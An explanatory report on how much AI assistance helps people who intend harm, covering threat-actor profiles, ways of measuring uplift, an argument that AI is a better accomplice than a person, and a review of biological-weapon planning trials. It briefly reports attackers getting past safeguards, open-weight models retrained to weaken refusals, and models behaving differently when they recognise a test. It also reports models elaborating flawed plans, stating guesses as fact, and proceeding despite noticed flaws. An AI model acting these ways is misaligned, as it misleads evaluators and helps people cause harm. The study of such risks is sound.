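# AI as an accomplice: how AI assistance changes the threat from people who intend harm

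## Malicious actors, AI assistance and the meaning of uplift

The malicious use of artificial intelligence (AI) is its use by people who intend to harm others, whether by defrauding them, breaking into their computers or attacking them physically. A *malicious actor* may be one person, a group or a state. Many people who want to do serious harm lack the knowledge, time, ideas or helpers to do it. AI systems now answer questions on nearly any subject at any hour, and some carry out long tasks by themselves, so researchers, governments and AI companies have begun to ask how much AI makes up for what such people lack. They call this *uplift*.

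The evidence varies greatly between kinds of harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, treats fraud and blackmail with AI-generated content as well documented, though nobody has good figures on how common they are. AI companies also report that state-linked groups use their tools in cyberattacks. There is less evidence on biological weapons. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 as a precaution, because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice. Failing to rule out such help does not show that the models provide it.

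### Chatbots, agents, safeguards and open-weight models

A chatbot is a program that uses a large language model, trained on vast amounts of text, to reply in ordinary language to whatever a user types. An AI agent uses the same sort of model to carry out tasks with many steps. It can search the web, write and run code, check the result and try again, and the user may do little more than set the goal. Someone who intends harm can therefore have an agent do some of the work, whereas a chatbot can only give them advice.

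To limit misuse, providers train models to refuse some requests, filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for suspicious patterns, and restrict some models to approved customers. They combine these safeguards so that one catches what another misses. But according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), skilled attackers in tests got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten tries.

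Most of these measures work only while the provider runs the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Zhang (2026) explains in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the developer can then no longer monitor the model, update its filters or take it back, and that users can retrain it to weaken its refusals. Zhang cites estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. If that lag holds, the safeguards on a closed model give temporary protection, because within about a year people can run a similar model without them.

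### Who the actors are

A lone attacker usually has little money and nobody to share the work with, so the plan is limited by what one person knows and has time to do. A small group can pool skills, though often without clear roles. Organised militants have a command structure and specialists, and may recover when something fails. Criminal groups may have money and expertise, but their expertise is in whatever makes money, which is more often fraud or hacking than biology. States can draw on laboratories and trained staff, and can wait years for a result.

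These labels hide a lot of variation, and Zhang proposes describing an actor by six graded attributes instead: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, facilities, money and time. The lowest level of organisation is a single person or a cluster of up to four, and the highest is an institution of a hundred or more. Money ranges from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months. An actor can rate high on some attributes and low on others. A small cell of extremists, for example, may have almost no money or equipment but know its subject well and be patient. What AI can add depends on the profile, since a novice needs it to fill gaps in knowledge, while an expert would use it to work faster or to talk through ideas.

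AI companies are often vague about which malicious actors they have in mind. Most large developers have published policies with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Zhang collected every description of the people these policies are meant to guard against from the twelve in place in April 2026. The most specific came from the company Magic, which described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others wrote only "well-resourced" or "low-skilled", and some described no actor at all. Two companies can therefore both report on "novice uplift" but have quite different kinds of people in mind.

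An older government forecast shows how much the benefit of AI depends on who is using it. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a January 2024 assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), estimated how much AI would help hackers over the following two years. It gave separate ratings for top states, for organised crime and mid-level states, and for less-skilled hackers. The NCSC expected the least skilled to gain most in phishing and similar deception, though "from low base". It expected AI to give them no help in moving through a network after breaking in, and to help states only a little. AI has since become far better at hacking than the NCSC assumed, so the ratings are out of date. But in a May 2025 follow-up, the NCSC still expected only highly capable states to get the full benefit in advanced operations in the near term, with most other groups adapting commercial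 and open-source models.

### Planning and execution

Harmful planning means choosing the aim of an attack or crime, gathering knowledge, ordering the steps and anticipating what could go wrong. Execution is carrying out the plan, which takes materials and skills and brings a risk of arrest. A chatbot can help with planning directly, but it affects execution only through a person who follows its advice. That person may lack the tacit knowledge the work requires, which is skill that people learn by practice and struggle to put into words. Hacking is the main exception, because its execution also happens on a computer, where an AI agent can take part.

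A better plan raises the chance of success only to the extent that planning was the obstacle. Someone who already had a workable plan but could not obtain the equipment gains little from a better one.

### Uplift as a comparison

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the extra harm a person can do with a leading AI model, beyond what the same person could do with search engines, published documents and ordinary software. What the person can do without the AI is the *baseline*. By this definition, uplift depends on the person and the task as well as the model. The same model might help a beginner a great deal and a specialist not at all, or help a beginner with one task but not another. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, an experimental study published in 2025, similarly argues that the concept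 stays vague until someone specifies the actor, their goal and their resources.

Not everyone uses "uplift" this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes four usages. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Security Institute reserves the term for harmful tasks, Anthropic applies it to weapons risks without defining how to measure it, and OpenAI has used it for a model's improvement over an earlier one. OpenAI's usage does not involve people, so figures reported under it cannot be compared with the others.

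A chatbot can therefore answer a harmful request without providing uplift. The answer may be wrong or easy to find with a search, and the user may be unable to judge whether it is good or to act on it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a study of 527 people with little training who wrote attack plans on paper involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Experts found expert-quality instruction in 19% to 69% of the AI-assisted plans, depending on the field, which was enough to meet the study's threshold in all four fields. But the AI improved the plans over internet search by enough to meet the study's test for material uplift in only one field.

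Two formulas express the comparison:

- relative uplift = success rate with AI ÷ success rate without AI
- absolute uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI, in percentage points

Suppose AI raises the success rate from 10 in 100 attempts to 20 in 100 in one case, and from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 in another. Relative uplift is 2 in both cases, but absolute uplift is 10 percentage points in the first and 0.1 in the second. Over a thousand attempts, that means 100 extra successes in the first case and one in the second. Saying only that AI "doubled" the success rate doesn't distinguish between them. The case with the smaller absolute uplift can still be more worrying, because the harm from a single success can range from a stolen password to a massacre.

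Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio *U* = HAI / H, the performance of the human with AI divided by that of the human alone, because it is easy to read and has no units, so researchers can compare it across tasks. That is reasonable for success rates, but many studies divide one average quality score by another, and the result then depends on where the marking scale begins. A rise from 2 to 4 on a scale from 0 to 10 gives a ratio of 2. If the same scale were numbered from 1 to 11, the rise would be from 3 to 5 and the ratio would be 1.67. A doubled score also does not mean a doubled chance of success.

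The ratio also breaks down when the baseline is zero, because it becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that somebody can now do what they could not do at all without AI, and that the case deserves the closest scrutiny. That makes sense, but a small study can produce an infinite ratio even when some people could succeed unaided. If ten unaided people all fail, the true success rate for people like them could still be as high as about one in four.

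Measured uplift also depends on the baseline. Most studies use ordinary internet search, but search engines now include AI, and older models are free to download. Suppose people succeed 10% of the time with plain search, 18% with last year's model and 20% with a new one. The new model's relative uplift is 2 against search and about 1.1 against its predecessor. The smaller figure may matter more to a company deciding whether to release the model, but a government that wants to know how much the danger has grown since chatbots appeared needs the larger one. Comparing each release only with the one before can miss a large total increase made up of small steps.

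### What four kinds of evidence can show

Most claims about AI and malicious actors rest on one of four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it records | Comparison with people who lack the AI | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model benchmark | The model's answers to fixed questions or tasks | None, though some give a score for human experts | None |
| Expert scoring of written plans | Experts' marks for accuracy, completeness or likely success | Only if the study also collects unaided plans | None; experts estimate it |
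| Randomised trial of people | What people achieve with the AI and without it | Built in | Sometimes, on a harmless substitute task |
| Real case | What an actual offender did | None; investigators have to infer it | Real, or really attempted |

Benchmarks are cheap to run and easy to repeat. One that Zhang describes consists of 322 questions about practical problems in virology, all written by specialists with doctorates. A high score shows that a model can produce the knowledge, but not that a novice could draw it out, recognise it and use it. A low score is less reassuring than it used to be, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues note, and may perform differently in the two.

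Expert scoring gets closer to what a person would produce. Gupta and colleagues had at least four specialists score each plan without knowing whether its writer had used AI. The scores are still forecasts of events that nobody will allow to happen, and biosecurity specialists disagree widely about how much AI adds. Expert scoring is also weaker without a comparison group. Red-teaming, in which specialists try to get harmful output from a model themselves, usually stops once the output appears. Vaccaro and colleagues object that this leaves out both what a user could do with the output and what the same user could have found without the model.

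A randomised controlled trial provides the missing comparison. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the AI, so the groups differ on average only in their access to it, and any difference in results beyond chance comes from that access. Vaccaro and colleagues also want a third condition in which the AI does the task alone, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the person contributed anything or merely passed on the model's answer. Researchers cannot run trials on truly harmful tasks, so they use substitutes. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking whether uplift on a substitute predicts uplift on similar tasks. This would help, but researchers would still have to guess whether the result extends to the harmful task itself.

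Such experiments are scarce. In January 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues collected the public evaluations of language models on harmful tasks and listed nine. Four gave no sample size, the largest stated sample was 100 people, and only one had released its data. Those that gave ratios reported values from 0.94 (slightly worse with AI) to 2.5. Larger trials have appeared since, including one by Gupta and colleagues. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies of all sorts, including harmless ones. The studies had a median of 110 participants, and the researchers never expect to publish some of the results.

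The rarer an outcome is, the more people a trial needs to detect a doubling in its rate. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of catching a real effect), a researcher needs about 200 people in each group to detect the invented rise from 10 to 20 in 100, but about 23,500 in each to detect a rise from 1 to 2 in 1,000. No one will run a trial that large, so for rare and catastrophic crimes, researchers measure easier pieces of the task or award marks for partial progress, and draw inferences from those results.

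Unlike the other evidence, real cases involve people who intend harm, actual obstacles and actual consequences. But they don't show how the same person would have done without AI. A chat log recovered from a suspect's phone proves that the person used AI, but not whether they would have got just as far with a search engine. Known cases are also a skewed sample, because they include only people whom the police caught or whom an AI company noticed and chose to report.

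### Why a measurement can be too low or too high

Refusals are one reason a study might understate uplift. A participant whose chatbot declines to help scores no better than someone without it, while a determined offender might persist or switch to an open-weight model. The refusal rate can also change during a study. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues in an interview that the same model had begun to refuse far more often after an unannounced update.

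Uplift also depends on people's experience with AI. Another interviewee expected little uplift in people who had never used AI, but considerably more if they had six months to learn. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, includes examples of what inexperienced users may not realise, such as that they can upload a photograph of an experiment and ask what went wrong. Participants in the comparison group may also secretly use AI, which shrinks the measured difference between the groups. And by the time a study appears, developers have usually released a better model than the one tested.

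Researchers have to pick one route to a harmful end and test that, so a finding of no uplift is little evidence about the routes they left out. A strict statistical standard can also make such a finding more likely. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the gain was statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple tests, covered at least a tenth of the marking scale, and appeared both when people wrote plans from scratch and when they revised old ones. That standard guards well against false alarms, but Vaccaro and colleagues argue that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than wrongly suspecting a safe one, and they would have researchers report uncorrected results too. They have a point, although their own example of the smallest effect worth planning for is a fivefold gain, and a study just large enough to detect that could easily miss a doubling.

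Studies can also overstate uplift, often because they grade written text. Language models write fluently and at length, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns can raise scores without any gain in ability. Participants also know whether they have the AI, and those who expect it to help may try harder.

Researchers also give participants things that a real offender would have to find. Participants in the trial by Gupta and colleagues received the choice of weapon, the target and a budget, and volunteers in a laboratory experiment work in a laboratory that is already equipped. Suppose AI doubles the success rate in an equipped laboratory from 10% to 20%, but only one real offender in ten could obtain the equipment. Across all offenders, the rates would be 1% and 2%. Relative uplift would still be 2, but absolute uplift would fall from ten percentage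 points to one.

Removing safeguards for a test has a similar effect. Researchers measuring the most a model could do may need a version that does not refuse, and their result then overstates what an ordinary customer would get from the public product. The result may be about right for an open-weight model, since users can remove the refusals themselves.

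## The argument that AI is a better accomplice than a person

Someone who wants to do serious harm can work alone or look for helpers. Helpers are hard to find, and they may be incompetent, back out or go to the police. Several writers on AI and terrorism suggest that AI could do much of what a helper does without these drawbacks. None of them makes the whole argument, so the seven premises below reconstruct it from what each says.

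The largest share of this argument comes from *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay of January 2026 by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The essay is mostly about what more capable AI could do in future. Jonathan Hall's *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (2025) deals with the chatbots of the time and mostly with more ordinary attacks. Hall, a barrister, was the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation until November 2026.

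1. AI gives advice as good as a skilled helper's. Amodei fears that it could make anyone the equal of a virologist with a doctorate. Hall makes a smaller claim, that a lone attacker could get technical advice from a chatbot instead of "a specialist human contact".
2. It works without tiring, cheaply and in many copies. Hall calls chatbots "patient, always available", and points out that AI gives propagandists a graphic designer's skills at low cost. Amodei imagines people all over the world renting one or more AI "geniuses".
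3. It contributes ideas the attacker would not have had. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, lists suggesting ideas among the ways AI can help with planning. Amodei goes further and worries that far more capable models might discover how to make dangerous things that nobody can make today.
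4. It helps where people would refuse. Amodei applies this to dictators, who need people to carry out their orders and sometimes find that those people have limits. A dictator with powerful enough AI would not face such limits.
5. It does not inform or defect. Hall comes nearest to this with the remark about the specialist contact, since a plotter who consults nobody has nobody who can talk. But Hall does not draw that conclusion.
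6. Its advice carries over into action. Amodei compares AI to tech support: it could lead an average person through a long and complicated process, and help fix what went wrong, over weeks or months.
7. So people who wanted to do harm but lacked the means will do more of it. Amodei predicts that if AI removed the limits on ability, a substantial number of people who want to kill but lack the skill would start to do so.

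The seventh is really the conclusion. It also assumes that a lack of means is what has held these people back, which the first six do not cover.

### Ability and motive

Amodei builds on the computer scientist Bill Joy's warning in 2000 that new technologies would bring "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". Large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability. As long as only a few highly trained people have the ability, the danger from any one person or small group stays limited. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but probably cannot cause an epidemic.

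Amodei suspects that people with more ability even tend to have less motive. Anyone able to release a plague is probably a resourceful molecular biologist with a doctorate, and so is likely to have a stable personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. Such a person seldom wants to kill strangers for no benefit. Amodei gives some exceptions. The mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, who worked in biodefence, seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. But none of them used a contagious disease. Aum tried to make biological weapons and failed, even though it had a member trained in virology.

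AI could give a loner the ability of a virologist without the years of training or the career and temperament that usually come with them. Amodei thinks there may be a large number of malicious but otherwise average people, and that if killing millions became easy, one of them would eventually do it. Biology worries Amodei most, but the argument applies to any field where great destruction is possible but takes skill and discipline. AI might also let people who already have the expertise do more damage.

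Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against a negative correlation between ability and motive. Amodei replies that we would see this pattern anyway if attacks require a lot of ability, because only able people would succeed, whatever everyone else with the motive is like. That is correct, but it means that the education of successful attackers is no evidence for a negative correlation either, so the correlation remains a plausible guess. The argument does not depend on it, because even if ability and motive were unrelated, few people would have both when each is rare, and spreading the ability widely would still create more of them.

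Sceptics said in 2023 that a search engine could already supply all the necessary information. Amodei answers that it never could, because some key steps and much of the practical know-how are not online in a form that a search engine could supply. According to Amodei, the sceptics then argued instead that chatbots offered only theory and could not help anyone obtain a weapon. Amodei responds by citing Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025, which suggested that AI was "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. Amodei does not give the success rate without AI, so the absolute increase could be large or tiny.

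Amodei's claim about the models of January 2026 is also narrower than the talk of loners suggests. He believed they were nearing the point where, without safeguards, they could guide someone with a degree in engineering or a science other than biology through the whole process of making a biological weapon. A graduate who can complete a technical project is more capable than a disturbed person with no skills and little discipline.

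Amodei thinks the best objection, which critics rarely raise, is that people who could use AI this way may not want to. A biological attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and does not fit the military-style fantasies that many violent people have. It would also take months of work, and most disturbed individuals may not have the patience. Amodei replies that motives can change for any reason or none, that committed terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers will put in great time and effort, and that one person with a very rare motive would be enough. Amodei would bet against an attack happening immediately after one becomes widely possible, but sees a serious risk across millions of people over a few years.

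The objection about patience is harder to answer than Amodei allows. The loner in the argument lacks discipline as well as skill. AI can supply the skill, and it never gets bored, but the user still has to keep going for months. The example of the 9/11 hijackers shows that the argument can still apply to committed terrorists. But they already had discipline, so AI would not be giving ability to the undisciplined loner Amodei began with.

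Amodei adds in a footnote that murderers seem to copy one another. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later. Amodei knows of no technological change that explains the shift. If violent people choose their methods by imitation, an easy new method might go unused for years and then spread quickly once somebody had used it. A lack of attacks in the first years after such a method became available would therefore not be very reassuring.

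### Chatbots and virtual planners

Hall expects much less than Amodei does. Hall's report leaves open how much practical help chatbots can give someone planning an attack, and suggests that the gains may be "incremental rather than dramatic" and matter most to lone attackers. A chatbot could save them from downloading instruction manuals and make complicated instructions easier to follow. But chatbots sometimes make things up, getting past their safeguards takes time, and plotters may worry about who can see what they type into an online service.

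Part of this account is out of date. When Hall wrote, only one known attacker appeared to have discussed plans with a chatbot. By October 2026, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* had analysed twelve violent plots in which plotters used one. Hall also left AI agents out of the assessment, which was reasonable at the time but probably makes Hall's estimate too low for crimes that people commit on computers.

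Hall worries more about how a chatbot might affect somebody's intentions. Talking to one can feel like talking to "a friend, mentor or omniscient guide", and a lonely person already drawn to extreme ideas might hear nothing to contradict them. The seven premises mostly leave out this effect. Human accomplices give encouragement as well as advice, and some people drop a plan because nobody encouraged them.

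For years, militants in conflict zones used social media to find people in other countries, urge them to attack and coach them. Researchers call these militants *virtual planners*. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, said in DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) that lone attackers have to some extent turned to ChatGPT and similar tools for this support, but that AI has not replaced human planners.

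The comparison works better for coaching than for recruiting. A virtual planner went looking for people and had an organisation to draw on, whereas a chatbot responds to whoever opens it, and someone who asks it about an attack has usually got the idea elsewhere. Extremists could try to close this gap by building their own chatbots, which CSIS thinks could act as recruiter, mentor and confidant. In 2025, Hall knew of no chatbot designed for radicalisation.

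Dass also disagrees with the seventh premise, expecting more attacks that involve AI but not expecting AI to cause many more attacks or to make them more successful. Both expectations can be right, because if people who would once have found a virtual planner now use a chatbot, the number of AI-assisted attacks rises while the total stays the same. AI adds to the total only if it coaches better than the planner did or reaches people whom no planner would have found. Its reach seems more likely to matter, since a planner could talk to only a limited number of people at once.

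### A better reference source or a replacement for the group

Adam Hadley, who directs the monitoring organisation Tech Against Terrorism, told DW that a determined person will eventually find most information without AI, but that AI changes how quickly, easily and completely they find it. Hadley was far more worried that chatbots are conversational, because having a coach is quite different from having a manual.

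In the weak version of the argument, AI gives a person clearer answers sooner than a search engine or manual would, but the person does everything else as before. In the strong version, AI replaces the specialists, planners and helpers the person would otherwise have needed.

| Premise | Weak version: a better reference source | Strong version: a replacement for the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Skilled advice | AI only has to beat a search engine or manual | Essential, in every skill the group would have supplied |
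| 2. Tireless, cheap, many copies | Helpful, because more people can use it | Essential, because AI must do much of the group's work |
| 3. New ideas | Unnecessary | Essential only if the attacker has no workable plan |
| 4. Help where people refuse | Essential for some useful questions | Essential for the plan as a whole |
| 5. No informing or defecting | Helpful | Essential if AI is to be safer than human helpers |
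| 6. Advice becomes action | Essential where knowledge was the obstacle | Essential throughout, including physical work |
| 7. More harm follows | Some people lacked only information | Some people lacked only helpers |

The weak version rests on few assumptions and supports a modest conclusion. CSIS largely accepts it and expects "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors". Amodei's argument about biology falls between the two versions. In that argument, the AI does far more than a reference source because it replaces an expert teacher, but the attacker still does the work by hand.

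CSIS rejects the strong version for terrorism. It agrees that AI lets individuals and small groups do things that used to take more people, money and time. But untrained attackers often fail through stress, inexperience or bad logistics, and advanced operations need trust, coordination, finance and practical experience. The brief concludes that AI "does not replace organizational infrastructure". A chatbot also cannot do physical work such as driving a car or keeping watch. Amodei writes that AI systems acting on their own could pay or manipulate people to do physical tasks for them. An attacker's AI might do the same, but those people could refuse or go to the police, so hiring them would bring back the problems that premises 4 and 5 are supposed to remove.

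Many attackers have no group for AI to replace. Hall (2026) reports in *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* that in recent years terrorist organisations have mostly inspired attacks in Great Britain and seldom taken part in them. Elsewhere, they still do much of the killing. The four deadliest were responsible for over 4,000 of the world's roughly 7,500 terrorist deaths in 2024. Organisations like these already have fighters, and would use AI to help their members long before they used it to replace them.

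The strong version is much more convincing for hacking, where an AI agent can do the work itself. It is also convincing for the dictators Amodei describes. Repression takes many soldiers, police officers and informers, and their reluctance partly limits what a ruler can do. Automated weapons and surveillance could remove that limit. A government that controls its own models would also not have to get past anyone's safeguards. Amodei thinks the use of AI to seize or hold power deserves more worry than loners do, "likely substantially more so".

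### Which premises the conclusion can do without

The argument would be only slightly weaker if premise 3 were false, because most attackers use well-known methods. By CSIS's count, guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. The loner Amodei describes also has ideas already but lacks the skill to carry them out.

The conclusion can also hold if premise 1 is only partly true. An AI could give worse advice than a skilled person, and be a worse accomplice overall, but still increase the amount of harm, because it is available to loners who would never have found a human accomplice. Premise 2 mainly affects how many people AI reaches. If good advice were expensive or slow, fewer attackers would get it, but some still would.

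Premise 5 can fail only in part. An attacker who expects to die may not care what investigators find afterwards. But if AI companies reliably noticed plots and told the police in time, using AI would make an attack less likely, and AI would be a worse accomplice than most people.

The argument depends on premise 4, but that premise is easy to satisfy. An attacker needs only one capable model that will help, and can try several or download an open-weight one. The premise would be false only if every capable model within reach reliably refused.

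The argument depends on both premise 6 and premise 7, which are hard to satisfy together. An attack with a knife or a car takes hardly any skill, so advice is easy to act on, but lack of means was probably never what stopped people from carrying one out. Lack of ability does stop people from making a biological weapon, because the work is difficult even with good instructions. Dass and Amodei can therefore both be right. Dass is talking about ordinary terrorism, where AI may change little, and Amodei about rare catastrophes, where it could change a great deal if advice can make up for training. AI is most likely to increase the number of attacks between these extremes, which are too hard for most people alone but manageable with a good coach.

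## How much AI improves harmful plans

The first of the seven premises is the easiest to test, because researchers can compare written plans without anyone carrying them out. Most studies that do this are about biology, where a workable plan takes so much specialised knowledge that a skilled helper would make a big difference.

### Two trials from 2024

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND reported an early test of whether chatbots improve plans for a biological attack. Thirty-six people, some of them experts, worked in teams of three and played terrorists planning such an attack. Each person could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two chatbots. Experts scored the plans for feasibility, and no team produced a workable one. Teams with one chatbot scored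 slightly lower than the internet-only teams and teams with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

OpenAI published a larger trial in the same month, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. The trial included 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, the experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness than the experts without it. For the students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41. These differences were not statistically significant either.

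The two trials are weak evidence that chatbots made no difference. With about 25 experts in each condition, a trial is likely to detect only a large gain, of around 0.8 standard deviations or more. RAND had only four teams in each condition. Its participants also used public chatbots that sometimes refused to help, whereas OpenAI gave its experts a version that answered directly. Both trials used models from 2023, so their results are now mainly of historical interest.

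### Anthropic's trials of 2025

Most of the later evidence comes from Anthropic. *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, lists a plan-writing trial for Anthropic and none for the other six. Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group of eight to ten people had only the internet, and another group of eight to ten also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed marking scheme.

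In the trial of Claude Opus 4, the group with the model scored about two and a half times as high on average as those without it. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for that model, the company could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached a capability threshold, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. In a trial on a virology task in late 2025, ten biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 scored about twice as high as eleven without it.

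Amodei's estimate that AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the chance of success seems to rest on measurements like these. But the published trials measured plans' scores, and even a high-scoring plan cannot work if it lacks one essential step. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that in an earlier trial with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

### The trials of 2026

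For its next models, Anthropic counted critical errors directly. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model offered only to selected organisations, describes the method. Biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virology procedure that is already in the scientific literature. Twelve used Mythos Preview, ten used the older Claude Opus 4.6 and six had only the internet. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical errors, any of which would make the procedure fail.

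The biologists with Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, and those with Opus 4.6 made 6.6. The Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group. But nobody wrote a complete protocol, and even the best one from the Mythos Preview group had two critical errors. The trial had 28 participants. The figure of 33 biologists that has circulated mistakenly includes five protocols the model wrote alone.

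The groups were small enough for chance to affect the results. In the earlier trial, people using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, about one fewer than people using its successor. They could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped, but the difference could easily be luck. Part of the improvement that Mythos Preview seems to show could easily be luck too.

Error counts are also hard to translate into a chance of success. If the 18 errors were equally likely and independent, which is unrealistic, an average of 6.6 errors would give each step a 63% chance of being right, and all 18 would be right about 0.03% of the time. An average of 4.3 would raise the chance for each step to 76% and for all 18 to about 0.7%, which is 27 times as high. Anthropic had said in advance that it would consider an average below 1.8 errors notable. On the same assumptions, an average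 of 1.8 would give a flawless protocol about 15% of the time. So a steady fall in errors could produce almost no working plans for several generations of models and then quite a lot of them, though even a flawless protocol would be hard to carry out in a laboratory.

Anthropic also had people write plans for whole attacks. It continued this with two later models, reporting results for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September.

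| Model | Who wrote the plans with it | Comparison without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 10 biologists with doctorates | None | No plan was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed |
| Mythos 5 | 5 teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled AI user | None | Every plan had critical gaps |
| Mythos 5 | 7 chemists with doctorates | 3 chemists with internet only | Better than the comparison group; plausible on paper, with practical problems unsolved |
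| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's own science fellows | None | Marginally feasible, with significant gaps |

Only the chemists' trial had a comparison group, of three people. The other trials show how good the plans were, but not how much the model improved them. Participants' own impressions are a poor substitute for a comparison group. In the Mythos Preview tests, several experts independently concluded that the model helped most where the user knew least, but one of them pointed out that this might be partly an illusion, because people are bad at spotting errors outside their own field.

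### Good answers and poor judgement

The best models already answer specific questions better than most skilled helpers would. Mythos Preview scored 57% on a test of practical virology problems, while specialists averaged 22%. Premise 1 would be true if advising a plotter meant only answering separate questions.

The models do worse at judging a plan as a whole. Specialists who tested Mythos Preview found that it preferred complicated designs to simple ones that were more likely to work, and presented guesses as confidently as established facts. It also tended to elaborate on a user's bad idea without challenging it. Mythos 5 often noticed a flaw that the testers had planted in a request but went ahead anyway. Mythos 5.1 pushed back more on weak ideas, but it still began with optimistic plans and played down practical obstacles until challenged.

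An experienced human accomplice would probably tell a plotter early on that a plan was hopeless. A chatbot that instead improves every detail of the plan may even make an attack less likely, by keeping the plotter busy with something that won't work. This is only partly reassuring, because a user who knows the subject can ask harder questions and get better answers.

Anthropic asks its specialists to rate each model's help from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 means it is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it offers insights few people in the world could provide. The median for Mythos Preview was 2, and only two biologists gave it a 3. By September no specialist had given any model a 4. The panels are small and do not always agree. Of three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1, two gave it a 3 and one gave it a 0.

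The specialists also often produced largely feasible plans with the models, while the trial participants did not. This suggests that the models add to expertise more than they replace it. But the comparison is imperfect, because the specialists could probably have written feasible plans without AI, and in some of these exercises they rated their own plans.

### How much time the models save

AI can help someone make a harmful plan better or finish it sooner. To measure speed without asking for an attack plan, Anthropic set a harmless research problem about protecting crops from disease. In the Mythos 5 exercise, six biologists were each paired with an expert in using AI, and each pair had 16 hours. Three pairs had specialist knowledge of plant disease and three were generalists. Independent graders ranked two of the generalist pairs above all the specialist pairs. The graders estimated that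 the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five biologists, the specialist teams did slightly better because they noticed technical details that the model had missed and could suggest alternatives. The graders still could not reliably tell the specialist teams from the others.

These results are the best evidence for premise 1 in its strong form, in which AI replaces the specialist a plotter would otherwise need. But all the participants were trained biologists, so the exercises show only that AI can largely make up for a missing speciality in people who already have a biology education. Each biologist also had a human partner who was good at using AI. No team worked without a model, so the saving of 40 to 95 days is the graders' estimate rather than a measured difference.

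In November 2026 Anthropic reported on Claude Mythos 5.2, with 16 participants in each of two scenarios. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that work done with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Most participants said that they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. If the graders are right, the newer model saved people more time without getting them to a workable result. That time could help an attacker only if they used it to try again.

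### Which danger thresholds models have reached

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can significantly help stronger groups, such as a moderately funded team with expert support, to create new weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

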